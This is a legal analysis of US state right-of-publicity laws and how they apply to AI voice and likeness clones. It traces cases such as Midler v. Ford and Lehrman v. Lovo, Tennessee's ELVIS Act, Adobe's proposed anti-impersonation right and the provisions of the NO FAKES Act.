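# State right-of-publicity laws as the model for a federal right against AI impersonation

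## How state law protects a person's voice and likeness

In the United States, the right of publicity is a person's right to control certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name, likeness or voice. It exists only under state law. Congress has never passed a general version, so whether a singer can stop someone from imitating her voice depends on which state's law applies. Few people outside entertainment and advertising had reason to care about these differences until AI made it cheap to produce digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance in a performance they did not give. In April 2023, "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-made versions of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, went viral. In *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*, the law professor Rothman (2023) writes that a Senate hearing on AI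 and copyright that July became, to a surprising degree, a hearing on the right of publicity. Adobe proposed a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right at the hearing, and a bill for a national right in one's voice and visual likeness, the NO FAKES Act, followed within months.

The right of publicity differs from related rights, such as copyright, in what a plaintiff has to show. Copyright protects works, such as a song or a recording of it, but not a voice itself. Under federal copyright law, a new recording that merely imitates an old one does not infringe the copyright in the old recording. Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, applied that rule to AI voice clones. Copyright can also defeat a publicity claim. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, gives the example of Laws v. Sony Music (2006), where a singer objected to the reuse of her recording in someone else's song. The appeals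 court held that the copyright holder could license the recording without asking her, and that federal copyright law preempted (displaced) her state claim.

Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, so it usually doesn't cover a flattering fake. False endorsement, a claim under the federal trademark statute, requires a use connected with goods or services that is likely to confuse buyers. The law professor Ramsey (2024) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that it may therefore not cover sexually explicit deepfakes. In most states, a right-of-publicity plaintiff need not prove falsehood or confusion, because the wrong is using the person's identity without permission.

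### How the right grew

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected the claim of Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters. The legislature responded in 1903 with the first statute of this kind, which barred using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. That law survives, with "voice" added, as sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. Georgia's supreme court recognized a similar claim in 1905 without a statute, and courts in many other states followed. Judges and legislators in this period thought of these claims as a matter of privacy.

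Haelan v. Topps (1953) gave the right its present name. Haelan, a chewing-gum company, had exclusive contracts to print certain baseball players' photographs, but its rival Topps used the same players anyway. Topps argued that a player had only a privacy right, which protected his feelings and could not be transferred to a company. The federal appeals court in New York held that he also had a "right of publicity" and could grant it exclusively. A person could now license or sell the use of their identity, but someone else might then end up controlling it.

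The Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity once, in Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard (1977). An Ohio television station filmed Hugo Zacchini being shot from a cannon at a fair and broadcast the whole act, about fifteen seconds, on the news. The Court held, 5–4, that the First Amendment did not shield the station from liability. The case is a narrow precedent for AI replicas because the station showed real footage of a complete performance, not an imitation.

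### How many states

In 2023 Senator Amy Klobuchar said about half the states had right-of-publicity laws, which is about right for statutes alone. Crowell & Moring's *AI and the Right of Publicity* counts 25 states with statutes and about 38 that protect the right in some form. Kozuchowski (2025) gives a total of roughly 35 for statutes and case law together. Rothman includes almost every state and finds none that has rejected the right for living people. Her count includes the appropriation tort, an older privacy claim against taking someone's identity for one's own benefit, which the standard restatement of American tort law treats as the same right.

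Rothman's count is the useful one for determining whether a living person has any claim, and "half" badly understates how many states allow one. Half the states lack a statute defining the right, and often also lack the fixed damages that make a small case worth bringing.

### Where the states part ways

The right of publicity depends less on fame than its reputation suggests. California passed section 3344 of its Civil Code in 1971 to protect people who were not famous. They could rarely prove a market loss, so they needed statutory damages, a sum fixed by law. Fame matters more in laws that protect people after death. California's section 3344.1 covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died. New York's section 50-f, passed in 2020, protects dead people against digital replicas only if they lived in the state and performed for a living.

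Fame also matters when the defendant has imitated a voice rather than replayed a recording of it. Authors Alliance published an account of the leading case, Midler v. Ford, alongside its *Some Initial Thoughts on the US Copyright Office Report on AI* (2024). In 1986 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. She refused, and the agency hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song, so copyright was no obstacle.

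The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Midler in 1988. She could not rely on Section 3344 because the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's. She won under common law, which judges make case by case. The court limited its holding to deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell a product. Tom Waits won on the same theory in Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), over a Doritos radio advertisement sung by an imitator. The court upheld about $2.4 million in damages and also accepted a false endorsement claim.

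Authors Alliance considers it logical and straightforward to extend Midler to AI voices. That is probably true for a star imitated in a commercial, but not for a working singer whom the public cannot name, because the court limited its ruling to widely known voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) removes this limit by protecting everyone's voice, and it defines "voice" to include a simulation.

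States also differ on whether the use must be commercial. California's Section 3344 covers uses on products or in advertising and selling. New York requires a use for "advertising" or "trade", and its courts interpret trade as a use that would draw business to the firm. California's common-law right is broader because the defendant's advantage may be commercial "or otherwise". Missouri's right is also common-law, and Rothman reads its leading case, Doe v. TCI Cablevision (2003), as recognizing a publicity claim for commercial advantage and an appropriation claim for any advantage. Tennessee's law goes furthest, since anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize it, can be liable even without a sale or advertisement.

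The remaining differences are easier to see side by side.

| | California | New York | Tennessee | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues | No term set by statute |
| Remedies for the living | $750 or actual loss, whichever is greater, plus profits; the loser pays legal fees | Injunction and actual loss; punitive damages for knowing use; one year to sue | Injunction, actual loss and profits; criminal penalties possible | Loss proved in court |
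| Expressive uses outside the right | News, public affairs, sports, political campaigns; transformative works | Newsworthy uses and matters of public interest | News, comment, parody and similar uses, so far as the First Amendment protects them | Works that do not mainly exploit the identity's commercial value |

In the states that recognize a post-mortem right, it lasts from 10 to 100 years after death, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026).

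The word "transformative" in the California column comes from Comedy III v. Saderup (2001). Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that owned the comedians' rights sued. California's supreme court asked whether the likeness was raw material for something new or the substance of what he was selling. It ruled against Saderup because his drawing, though skilled, simply showed the Stooges as they looked.

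Federal appeals courts later applied the same test to a video-game maker whose avatars reproduced college athletes playing their own sports. Rothman recounts that a judge at one argument worried that a studio could otherwise reanimate Tom Cruise for another Mission: Impossible without hiring him. A realistic clone seems unlikely to pass this test, since it is meant to resemble the person. But a cloned voice may sing a new melody with new words, and it is hard to predict whether a court would focus on the song or the voice.

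### Suing the platform

The person who made a replica is often anonymous or unable to pay damages, so the natural defendant is the website hosting it. The federal law known as Section 230 shields online services from most liability for what users post, but it makes an exception for intellectual property law. Appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity claims. In Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property law, which leaves platforms immune from state publicity claims. In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the exception includes state law. It allowed a Philadelphia newscaster to pursue a publicity claim against Facebook after she found her photograph in online dating advertisements.

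Some legislatures have since labelled their publicity right "intellectual property", hoping to fit the exception. Rothman notes that a state cannot decide what a federal statute means, though the label could influence courts that follow Hepp.

### A publicity statute meets a voice clone

Judge Oetken of the federal trial court in Manhattan issued one of the first rulings on whether an older publicity law covers AI clones. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that they sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400, to buyers who promised to use them only for research or internal tests. They say that in 2023 they heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They allege that the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, which was selling clones of both actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Because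 Lovo had asked for dismissal, Oetken had to assume the allegations were true and decide only which claims could proceed.

The federal claims mostly failed. Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from, and Oetken reasoned that these voices were the product. He compared them to the photographs in a Babe Ruth calendar, which an earlier court had found to be the calendar's content, not a sign of who made it. The copyright claims over the clones' output failed under the sound-alike rule, but Sage could still pursue a claim over Lovo's use of a clip of her actual recording in its promotion. The contract claims also survived. So did the claims under New York's consumer protection law, because Lovo had told subscribers that they were buying full commercial rights. Oetken dismissed the fraud claim and common-law claims such as unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

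That left the publicity claim under sections 50 and 51. Lovo's best argument against it was reasonable. Lovo argued that the legislature must have meant to leave out living people because it had addressed digital replicas only for dead performers. Six months earlier, HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) had observed that nothing in the statute barred replicas of living people's voices, and had quoted the U.S. Copyright Office's finding that publicity laws are often "written too narrowly" for digital replicas.

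Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also reasoned that the one-year time limit, which normally runs from first publication, might not bar the claims, because Lovo's software kept producing new clips and each might count as a fresh publication.

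The ruling makes a strong case for its reading of "voice" but gives little guidance on other questions. Lovo raised no First Amendment or newsworthiness defense, and a single federal trial judge's reading does not bind New York's courts. Oetken also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings, because the complaint did not explain what training is, but he allowed the actors to amend it. They did, and Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 October, argues that the new version is still conclusory and speculative. Under Oetken's order, Lovo need not answer the surviving claims until he rules on that motion.

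### The new replica statutes

*Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections* (Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens, 2026) counts about a dozen states that have amended their publicity laws to address replicas expressly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act remains the broadest of the well-known laws. It covers people who publish a replica and those who knowingly distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's unauthorized voice or likeness. It also lets a record company enforce the rights of its contracted artists.

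Two California laws on replicas took effect in January 2025. AB 2602 voids certain contract terms that let a company use a performer's replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. As Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Your Voice, Your Likeness, Your Rights* explains, such a term is valid only if it clearly describes the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 removed the exemption for films and other audiovisual works that contain replicas of dead personalities.

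Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act to cover digitally created voices and likenesses, and Montana's law took effect in January 2026, according to WashU Law's *Intellectual Property*. Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* reports that in February 2025 Arkansas extended its law to AI simulations of a person's image or voice.

These laws differ most clearly on whether a replica must be likely to deceive. New York's post-mortem law covered only replicas likely to deceive the public until December 2025, when the legislature removed that condition. Washington added a deception requirement in an amended law that took effect on 10 June 2026. The law covers a "forged digital likeness", which must be indistinguishable from a genuine recording, misrepresent the person and be likely to deceive a reasonable viewer or listener. It provides a $3,000 civil penalty and damages for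 non-economic harm, and it protects people who have never lived in Washington if the use occurs there. Kalinowski and colleagues, who advise media companies, consider that last provision constitutionally suspect.

### One singer under four laws

A hypothetical session singer records jingles and backing vocals. Her colleagues recognize her voice at once, but the public has never heard of her. Someone clones her voice from her recordings without asking her. The cloned voice first sings in a furniture shop's commercial. A hobbyist then uses it for a new song and posts the song online, free and without advertising.

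The commercial gives her a claim nearly everywhere, though it is stronger in some states than in others. Her claim is clear in Tennessee, where the law covers the unauthorized use of a voice in advertising and defines a voice to include simulations. In New York she can rely on Oetken's reading, and being little known need not defeat her claim, since Lehrman and Sage relied partly on declarations from people in the trade to show that their voices were recognizable. She should sue quickly, because a finished commercial is a fixed recording and the fresh-publication argument that helped Lehrman and Sage against Lovo may not help her.

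California law is less clear than its reputation suggests. If a clone built from her recordings counts as her own "voice", she can recover at least $750 and her legal fees under section 3344, but she risks paying the shop's fees if she loses. If the clone counts as an imitation, the statute does not apply under Midler, and she must rely on common law. Rothman thinks the common-law right covers deepfakes of ordinary people, but a defendant would reply that Midler protected only widely known people. In Missouri, the shop clearly sought a commercial advantage, but Doe v. TCI concerned a hockey player's name, and she would have to persuade a court that her voice identifies her in the same way even though she is not famous.

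The states differ more on the free song. In New York, she probably has no claim against the hobbyist, because the song involves no advertising or trade and the state has no common-law right. A claim under California's section 3344 would likely also fail for lack of advertising or trade. She could sue under California's common law or Missouri's appropriation tort, since both cover uses for a non-commercial advantage. In either state, she would need to prove an injury and then answer the argument that a new song is protected expression. Tennessee makes the hobbyist liable for knowingly publishing her voice without authorization, unless the song qualifies as parody, comment or another protected use.

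If she cannot find the hobbyist, she can sue only the site that hosts the song, and the court would have to apply Section 230 to that claim before any publicity law. Federal courts in California must follow CCBill and would dismiss the claim. Neither CCBill nor Hepp binds the federal courts in New York, Tennessee or Missouri.

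## The case for a federal right, from Adobe's proposal to later witnesses

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, proposed a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) at the Senate hearing of 12 July 2023 because its customers, many of them illustrators and photographers, were worried about AI imitating their work. They were more concerned about their style than their voice or face. Anyone could now type an artist's name into an image generator and sell pictures that looked like the artist's own. Copyright would rarely stop this, because it does not protect style.

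### What Adobe proposed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), his written testimony as Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao proposed letting artists sue people who intentionally and commercially impersonate their work with AI tools. He also asked for statutory damages so that artists would not have to prove their losses, but he did not suggest an amount.

The testimony never mentions state publicity laws. It mentions a federal right of publicity in one sentence, as something Congress could create, in addition to protection for style, to address the commercial copying of people's likenesses.

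In his opening statement, Rao described a broader right that covered both style and likeness, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the official record of the hearing. When Senator Chris Coons, the chair, later asked him what a right of publicity might do, Rao called his proposal "similar to, but not exactly like, a right of publicity" and said it "would apply to everybody". He was also responding to Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, who had just urged the senators to think about ordinary people as well as stars.

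That promise fits badly with the rest of the proposal. If the right applies only when the impersonator seeks commercial gain, it doesn't cover a deepfake made to humiliate a classmate or a former partner, and such fakes are among the most likely to hurt someone who isn't famous. Rao left the exact test for impersonation to "6 months of deliberation" in Congress.

Adobe came closer to a test in a blog post of 12 September 2023, quoted in The Fashion Law. Its proposal would let people explore an artist's style, build on it in a unique way and sell the result under their own name, but would not let them type the artist's name into a prompt and pass off the output for money. The proposal is harder to apply to a seller who prompts with the artist's name, adds nothing, and signs the pictures himself. He deceives nobody about who made them, but he competes with the artist in her own style, which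 is the harm Rao's testimony set out to address.

### Who would pay, and who would not

Senator Thom Tillis asked the witnesses in writing who should be liable when a generative AI system infringes a copyright. Rao replied in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao* that a person who intentionally uses AI to imitate an artist's style or likeness should be accountable. He added that whether the toolmaker is also responsible should typically depend on its contract with the user. But the artist is not a party to that contract, so she would have a claim only against the user, who may be hard to find or short of money. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, by contrast, covers some distributors of cloning software.

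Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, pointed out that this arrangement would broadly benefit Adobe and its peers by making the impersonator the target of lawsuits. Axios' *Adobe proposes anti-impersonation law* (2023) had already noted Adobe's interest in both protecting creators and keeping new laws from restricting innovation too far. Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed stock pictures and other material it considered legally safe, so it had less to fear than rivals that had collected their data from the open web.

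Tillis asked which licensing arrangements had worked for copyright owners whose works are used to train AI models. Rao said he had seen none that solved the problem. He offered Adobe's proposed right against impersonation as the most direct remedy, alongside continued access to data. Adobe also favored a "Do Not Train" tag for artists to attach to their files. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who has worked on Marvel films, wanted much more, telling the senators that AI companies should obtain consent, give credit, pay, and disclose what they use.

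Adobe had a further commercial reason to care about style. Rao wrote that the company was testing a model that would let people pay to subscribe to an artist and make pictures in her style. Such a license would be worth more if the law stopped others from imitating her style for free.

None of this makes the proposal wrong, and Rao (2023) argued reasonably in *Why AI?* that it should be narrow because artists need room to build on one another's styles. But protecting artistic freedom does little to explain why contracts should determine the toolmaker's liability.

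### From likeness to style

State law supports Adobe's proposal least on artistic style. The closest thing to a precedent, Andersen v. Stability AI, concerns artists' names. Ortiz and other artists sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to The Fashion Law, they alleged that it had violated their publicity rights by using their names and advertising its ability to imitate their work. Ortiz told the senators that companies had used her name in this way thousands of times. A court could accept the publicity claim without giving artists a right in their style.

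Midler v. Ford is a better analogy. Bette Midler won because listeners recognized her in another woman's singing, and a buyer may recognize an illustrator in a picture just as quickly. But unlike Midler, who was born with her voice, an illustrator learns a style partly from other people and shares much of it with them. Copyright law also leaves style unprotected on purpose. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Sag (2023) explained that the freedom to emulate a work's general style follows from copyright's basic distinction between ideas and their expression. A federal style right would therefore restrict something that copyright leaves free for everyone to use, so Congress would need a reason beyond the current lack of protection.

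Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, wanted Congress to treat likeness and style separately. He thought clear rules made sense where a use of someone's likeness, especially their voice, falsely implies that they endorse a work or idea, but he considered free experimentation with style a different matter. Brooks was defending a company that Ortiz was suing, but his distinction matches the state laws better than Adobe's proposal does. He admitted that the lines are hard to draw and depend heavily on the facts, and suggested that courts might be the right place to draw them.

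Sag supported a national right of publicity for a different reason. His written testimony gave deepfakes that harass, injure and defame people priority over any copyright question. At the hearing he said he was "quite alarmed" by how the discussion of publicity rights was going, and that the law should protect people with no commercially valuable reputation. He would give them compensation for actual losses and injunctions, even if an injunction meant that a company had to retrain its model. He opposed statutory damages, which he called "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers", though he accepted that they also attract people with real grievances.

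Sag's two aims conflict, because California introduced fixed damages for people who weren't famous. An injunction would get a fake taken down, but a schoolteacher who could show no lost income might struggle to find a lawyer to seek one. His worry about opportunistic lawsuits is reasonable, and a low fixed sum or a cap might address it without abandoning fixed damages.

### The argument from state law

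Of the witnesses, Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, the record company of Drake and The Weeknd, relied most directly on state law. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Harleston (2023) asked for a federal right of publicity without mentioning the states. In his opening statement, he added that such a right would "clarify and harmonize" the states' protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then gave him thirty seconds to explain why state laws were not enough. He replied that they vary from state to state and that the right should become a form of intellectual property. Blackburn suggested that the federal law should preempt state law, and Harleston agreed.

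When Senator Amy Klobuchar later returned to the subject, Harleston told her that inconsistency mattered but preemption was more important. In his written replies, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston* (Harleston, 2023), he repeated that the law should protect an artist's persona as intellectual property, but he did not explain where state law falls short.

These short exchanges rest on three separate arguments for a federal right. State experience might show that the right is workable, gaps in state law might leave people unprotected, and differences between states might burden everyone who works across state lines. Each argument would justify a different federal law, so it matters which of them the evidence supports.

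Sag came closest to arguing that the state statutes are workable when he took his preferred remedy from them. They have traditionally let judges weigh whether an injunction is fair before granting one. Klobuchar asked Harleston how the statutes had helped artists in the states that have them. He described the scale of the problem, with hundreds of thousands of posts a day using the names of established artists, but gave no example of a statute that had helped.

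The Fashion Law reports that in 2023 Judge Wesley Hsu, of a federal trial court in California, refused to dismiss Kyland Young's publicity claim against NeoCortext, whose face-swap app, Reface, let users manipulate images of him. The ruling was preliminary and NeoCortext appealed, but Hsu could apply an existing right to a new kind of software without waiting for Congress.

The film industry's lawyers doubted that this experience applied to the federal right Congress was considering. Sheffner and Schell (2023), in *Right of Publicity and Privacy Developments*, observed that the right discussed in July seemed quite different in scope from state laws, which focus on commercial uses and often exclude expressive works. Sheffner (2024), testifying for the Motion Picture Association at a Senate hearing on 30 April 2024, said that existing law already clearly prohibits using someone's replica to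 endorse a product. If he is right, state law has its best record in advertising, where a new federal law would add the least.

**Gaps.** Klobuchar gave the simplest version of this argument, that in half the country a person harmed by a fake recording "has little recourse". Such a person usually has some claim, so the more serious gaps are in what the claims cover. For example, when Coons asked about remedies, Harleston said that some of Universal's artists had heard their cloned voices singing words they would never have sung, and he argued that commerciality is not always the proper standard for such cases. Such an artist might have no claim in New York, like the session singer in the example of the hobbyist's free song.

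Enforcement against platforms is the other large gap. Harleston wanted to give social media companies "a hook beyond copyright" for removing deepfakes. Copyright gives a record label a familiar way to demand removal, but it may not cover a cloned voice, and Section 230 may block a state publicity claim. After the 2024 hearing, Crabtree-Ireland asked on behalf of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA for a "notice and stay down" system (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, 2024). Platforms would have to keep a reported replica from reappearing, and uploaders could not file a counter-notice to have it restored. State publicity law offers no close model for this.

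Sag called the state rules a "hodgepodge" that a national law should replace. A year later, Authors Alliance wrote that new state laws were making the subject harder for creators, AI companies and consumers to navigate. The different outcomes for the session singer suggest that this complaint is fair. But a uniform rule helps a victim only if it protects them at least as well as the rule it replaces. A Tennessee singer could lose protection if a federal law displaced the ELVIS Act and covered less.

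Support for preemption was nonetheless broad in 2024. The panel, which Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* lists in full, included the singer FKA twigs and the head of Warner Music as well as Sheffner and Crabtree-Ireland. In his written replies, Sheffner noted that every witness who had addressed preemption favored a preemption clause. They may have wanted different clauses. His association sought to displace state law only for expressive works, such as the films its members make. Under that proposal, a furniture shop advertising nationally would still be subject to every state's law.

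Davies (2024), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Graham Davies*, raised a related concern for the Digital Media Association, whose members are streaming services. He wrote that they take most of their music from trusted partners and cannot know the full chain of rights behind it, and he feared that broad liability would punish careful companies along with careless ones. A single national rule would not make those rights easier to trace, because a service would still have to find out whether the singer had agreed.

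By the Senate hearing of 21 May 2025, a major platform, YouTube, supported the NO FAKES Act. Suzana Carlos of YouTube testified for the bill, as did the country singer Martina McBride and Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). A company that hosts videos in every state has a reason to prefer one set of rules, though it may disagree with performers about what those rules should be.

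### The Copyright Office's answer

In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public what legal rights already apply to AI material featuring a person's name, likeness or voice. It published its report on digital replicas in July 2024. Mondaq's *Closer to a Federal Right of Publicity* quotes the report's finding of an "urgent need" for federal protection.

The Office found state law both inconsistent and insufficient. Some states protect only certain groups of people, and several require plaintiffs to show that their identity has commercial value. Not every state protects voices, and those that do may cover only well-known voices or recordings of the actual voice. These findings support the argument from gaps more strongly than the argument from variety, and so do the Office's recommendations. It advised Congress to set a national minimum level of protection and let states add to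 it, rather than fully preempt state law.

The right it recommended was narrower than many state publicity rights because it would cover only replicas that are hard to tell from the real person. But it was also broader, because it would protect everyone, famous or not, and would not require a commercial use, since the harm is often personal. People would be liable for distributing a replica if they knew that it was a replica and that the person had not authorized it, but not for making one and keeping it private.

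The Office sided with Rao against Sag on monetary remedies. It thought statutory damages, or an award of legal fees to the winner, would let people without much money enforce their rights. It also recommended that people be able to license their replicas but not sell the right itself, so that nobody could permanently lose control of their own voice. This departs from the tradition of Haelan v. Topps, which treated the right of publicity as something a person could trade.

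The Copyright Office also considered protecting artistic style, the part of Adobe's proposal with the least support in state law, and advised leaving it out of the law for now. It took artists' concerns seriously but thought that other laws might already offer some remedies.

The White House has since entered the debate with its National Legislative Framework for AI, which RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement of 18 June, counts among the bill's sources of support. The RIAA represents record companies and campaigns for the bill, so this is an advocate's account of the framework. Presidential backing would help the bill's chances, but it is not evidence of how state laws have worked.

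### Where Adobe stands now

Adobe has publicly supported other bills. Adobe's *An artist's style is precious* (2024) said the company was "encouraged" by Representative Darrell Issa's Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, introduced that December. The bill would protect artists' likeness and voice from commercial misuse. Axios' *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, a sponsored article, says Adobe supports the bill and is still seeking a broader right in style.

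On 2 June 2026, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House introduced a bill on style, the CREATOR Act. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) endorses it as a federal right for visual artists against intentional, commercial imitation of their signature styles with AI. Artists could seek damages and demand that the imitation stop. The bill would not restrict parody, fan work or ordinary artistic influence. Adobe's announcement notes that some new proposals address voice and likeness but not a visual artist's style, without naming the NO FAKES Act.

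The new bill keeps most of what Rao asked for in 2023, but apparently changes whom artists could sue. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) reports that they could sue a platform as well as an individual for intentionally copying their style for commercial gain. Adobe's example of Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, shows why that might matter. To show off its technology, an AI platform itself generated images imitating her work without her permission, then approached her with them.

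The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* points out that the bill would not stop companies from training AI on artists' work without their consent, the practice Ortiz asked the senators to prevent in 2023.

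## What the NO FAKES Act takes from state law and what it changes

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and face. Its sponsors, led by Coons and Blackburn, released a discussion draft in October 2023. They introduced a first bill on 31 July 2024, according to Bill Sponsor's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024), and a second in April 2025, covered in Lima-Strong's *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (2025). Neither passed. The current version, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

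The official text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains both the bill as introduced and the substitute that the committee adopted. The two versions are mostly the same, and the provisions described here are in both except where the committee changed or added something.

| Provision | Closest model in state or copyright law | What the committee changed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a replica | Neither; close to the Copyright Office's advice | Nothing |
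| Ownership | Neither; no sale during life | Barred involuntary transfers too |
| Licenses | California for describing the uses; neither for the time limits | Living adults must sign for themselves |
| Term after death | Tennessee for renewal, California for the 70-year limit | Recordings on sale count as use |
| What counts as a violation | Tennessee | Nothing of substance |
| Knowledge | Tennessee for individuals, copyright for platforms | Added a limit for coincidental resemblance |
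| Tools | Copyright and Tennessee | Nothing |
| Exclusions | State law | Minor wording |
| Fixed damages | Both have them; the amounts are new | Nothing of substance |
| Takedown and counter-notice | Copyright, with additions | Left out players' own video-game content |
| Section 230 | States that call their right intellectual property | Nothing |
| Preemption | Neither | Nothing of substance |

### Who owns a replica

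The bill's definition of a digital replica requires a new, computer-made and "highly realistic" imitation of a voice or visual likeness that readily identifies a particular person. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered. It excludes sampling, remixing and remastering done with the copyright holder's permission, which is consistent with the result in Laws v. Sony Music.

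The federal right in the NO FAKES Act is narrower than state publicity law. It doesn't cover names, so it wouldn't help the artist Karla Ortiz against companies that use her name to advertise. It also covers only computer-made imitations, so Bette Midler would still need California's common law to sue over a backup singer who imitated her voice.

A person does not have to be famous to hold the right, but the definition leaves open who must be able to identify them. The session singer would argue, as Lehrman and Sage did in New York, that recognition within her trade is enough.

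The NO FAKES Act makes the right a property right that its owner can license but, as the Copyright Office advised, cannot sell while alive. The committee added that nobody can take the right through bankruptcy or a court order.

The NO FAKES Act also gives record companies a right to sue. Roll Call traces this provision to Tennessee's ELVIS Act. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) quotes the head of a Nashville songwriters' group as saying the whole bill "emulates" that law. A company qualifies if it has an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services, or an exclusive license to distribute even one work containing the artist's audio performance. The bill defines recording artists broadly enough to include session singers, so a label that released one song with a singer's backing vocals might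 be able to sue over a clone of her voice.

### Licenses and estates

A living adult can license replicas for at most ten years at a time. The license must be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. California's AB 2602 has a similar rule about describing uses, but only for performers who had no lawyer or union to represent them. The NO FAKES Act as introduced let an authorized representative sign for the performer, but the committee's version requires living adults to sign for themselves.

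A child's license lasts at most five years, needs a court's approval and ends when the child turns 18. None of these limits applies if a union agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the license.

The ten-year limit on licenses is weaker than it looks because a license can be exclusive and cover every use of a person's replica, and the parties can sign another when it ends. A film or song made under the license can also stay in circulation on the same terms after the license expires. The bill therefore stops a young singer from signing away her voice for life in one contract, but she can still give a company control of it for a decade.

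After a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time if they show authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness during the last two years of the current term. The right ends no later than 70 years after the person's death.

The committee made renewal much easier for performers' estates. Its version counts the commercial availability of a recording or film as public use if the person is readily identifiable in it. An estate with songs on a streaming service would then have to do little more than file a form and pay a fee every five years.

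The committee also added a procedure for people who died at least eight years before the bill becomes law. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so under the introduced version his first ten-year term would have expired long ago. The substitute would give his estate 90 days from the law's effective date to register the right, which the estate could then renew until 2047.

### Who is liable

The NO FAKES Act would prohibit displaying, distributing, transmitting or otherwise making a replica available to the public without authorization. In *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, Donaldson (2026) writes that people could be liable if they "produce or distribute" a replica, but the bill's text does not prohibit making one and keeping it private.

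A defendant can be liable under the bill without having sought money. The bill does require an effect on interstate or foreign commerce, or the use of the facilities of such commerce, but that requirement is the usual basis for Congress's power to legislate and does not concern the defendant's motive. Posting a free song online would almost certainly meet it.

Anyone other than a platform is liable only if they actually know that the material is an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoid finding out. This is close to Tennessee's rule and more lenient than copyright law, under which even an innocent copier can be liable. If the furniture shop bought its commercial from an agency and had no idea that the singer was a replica, it would owe nothing under the bill, as long as it withdrew the commercial as soon as feasible after finding out.

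The committee's version excuses a purely coincidental resemblance if the person has not achieved public recognition or if their voice or likeness has no commercial value. This defense matters once the person complains, because someone who created a synthetic narrator that resembles them by chance would not have known about the resemblance before then. The session singer could still win, since the clone came from her own recordings, but she might have to prove where it came from. A star with a commercially valuable voice would not face this defense at all, so fame makes a difference in a bill that otherwise treats everyone alike.

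The NO FAKES Act would hold companies that supply cloning software liable only if the software is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. The three alternatives closely follow copyright law's ban on tools for breaking digital locks, and the first resembles the ELVIS Act's test of primary purpose. The maker of a general voice generator or image editor would not be liable even if some customers misused it.

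Lovo would be a harder case. Because it allegedly sold its clones under invented names, it could argue that it had never specifically identified anyone.

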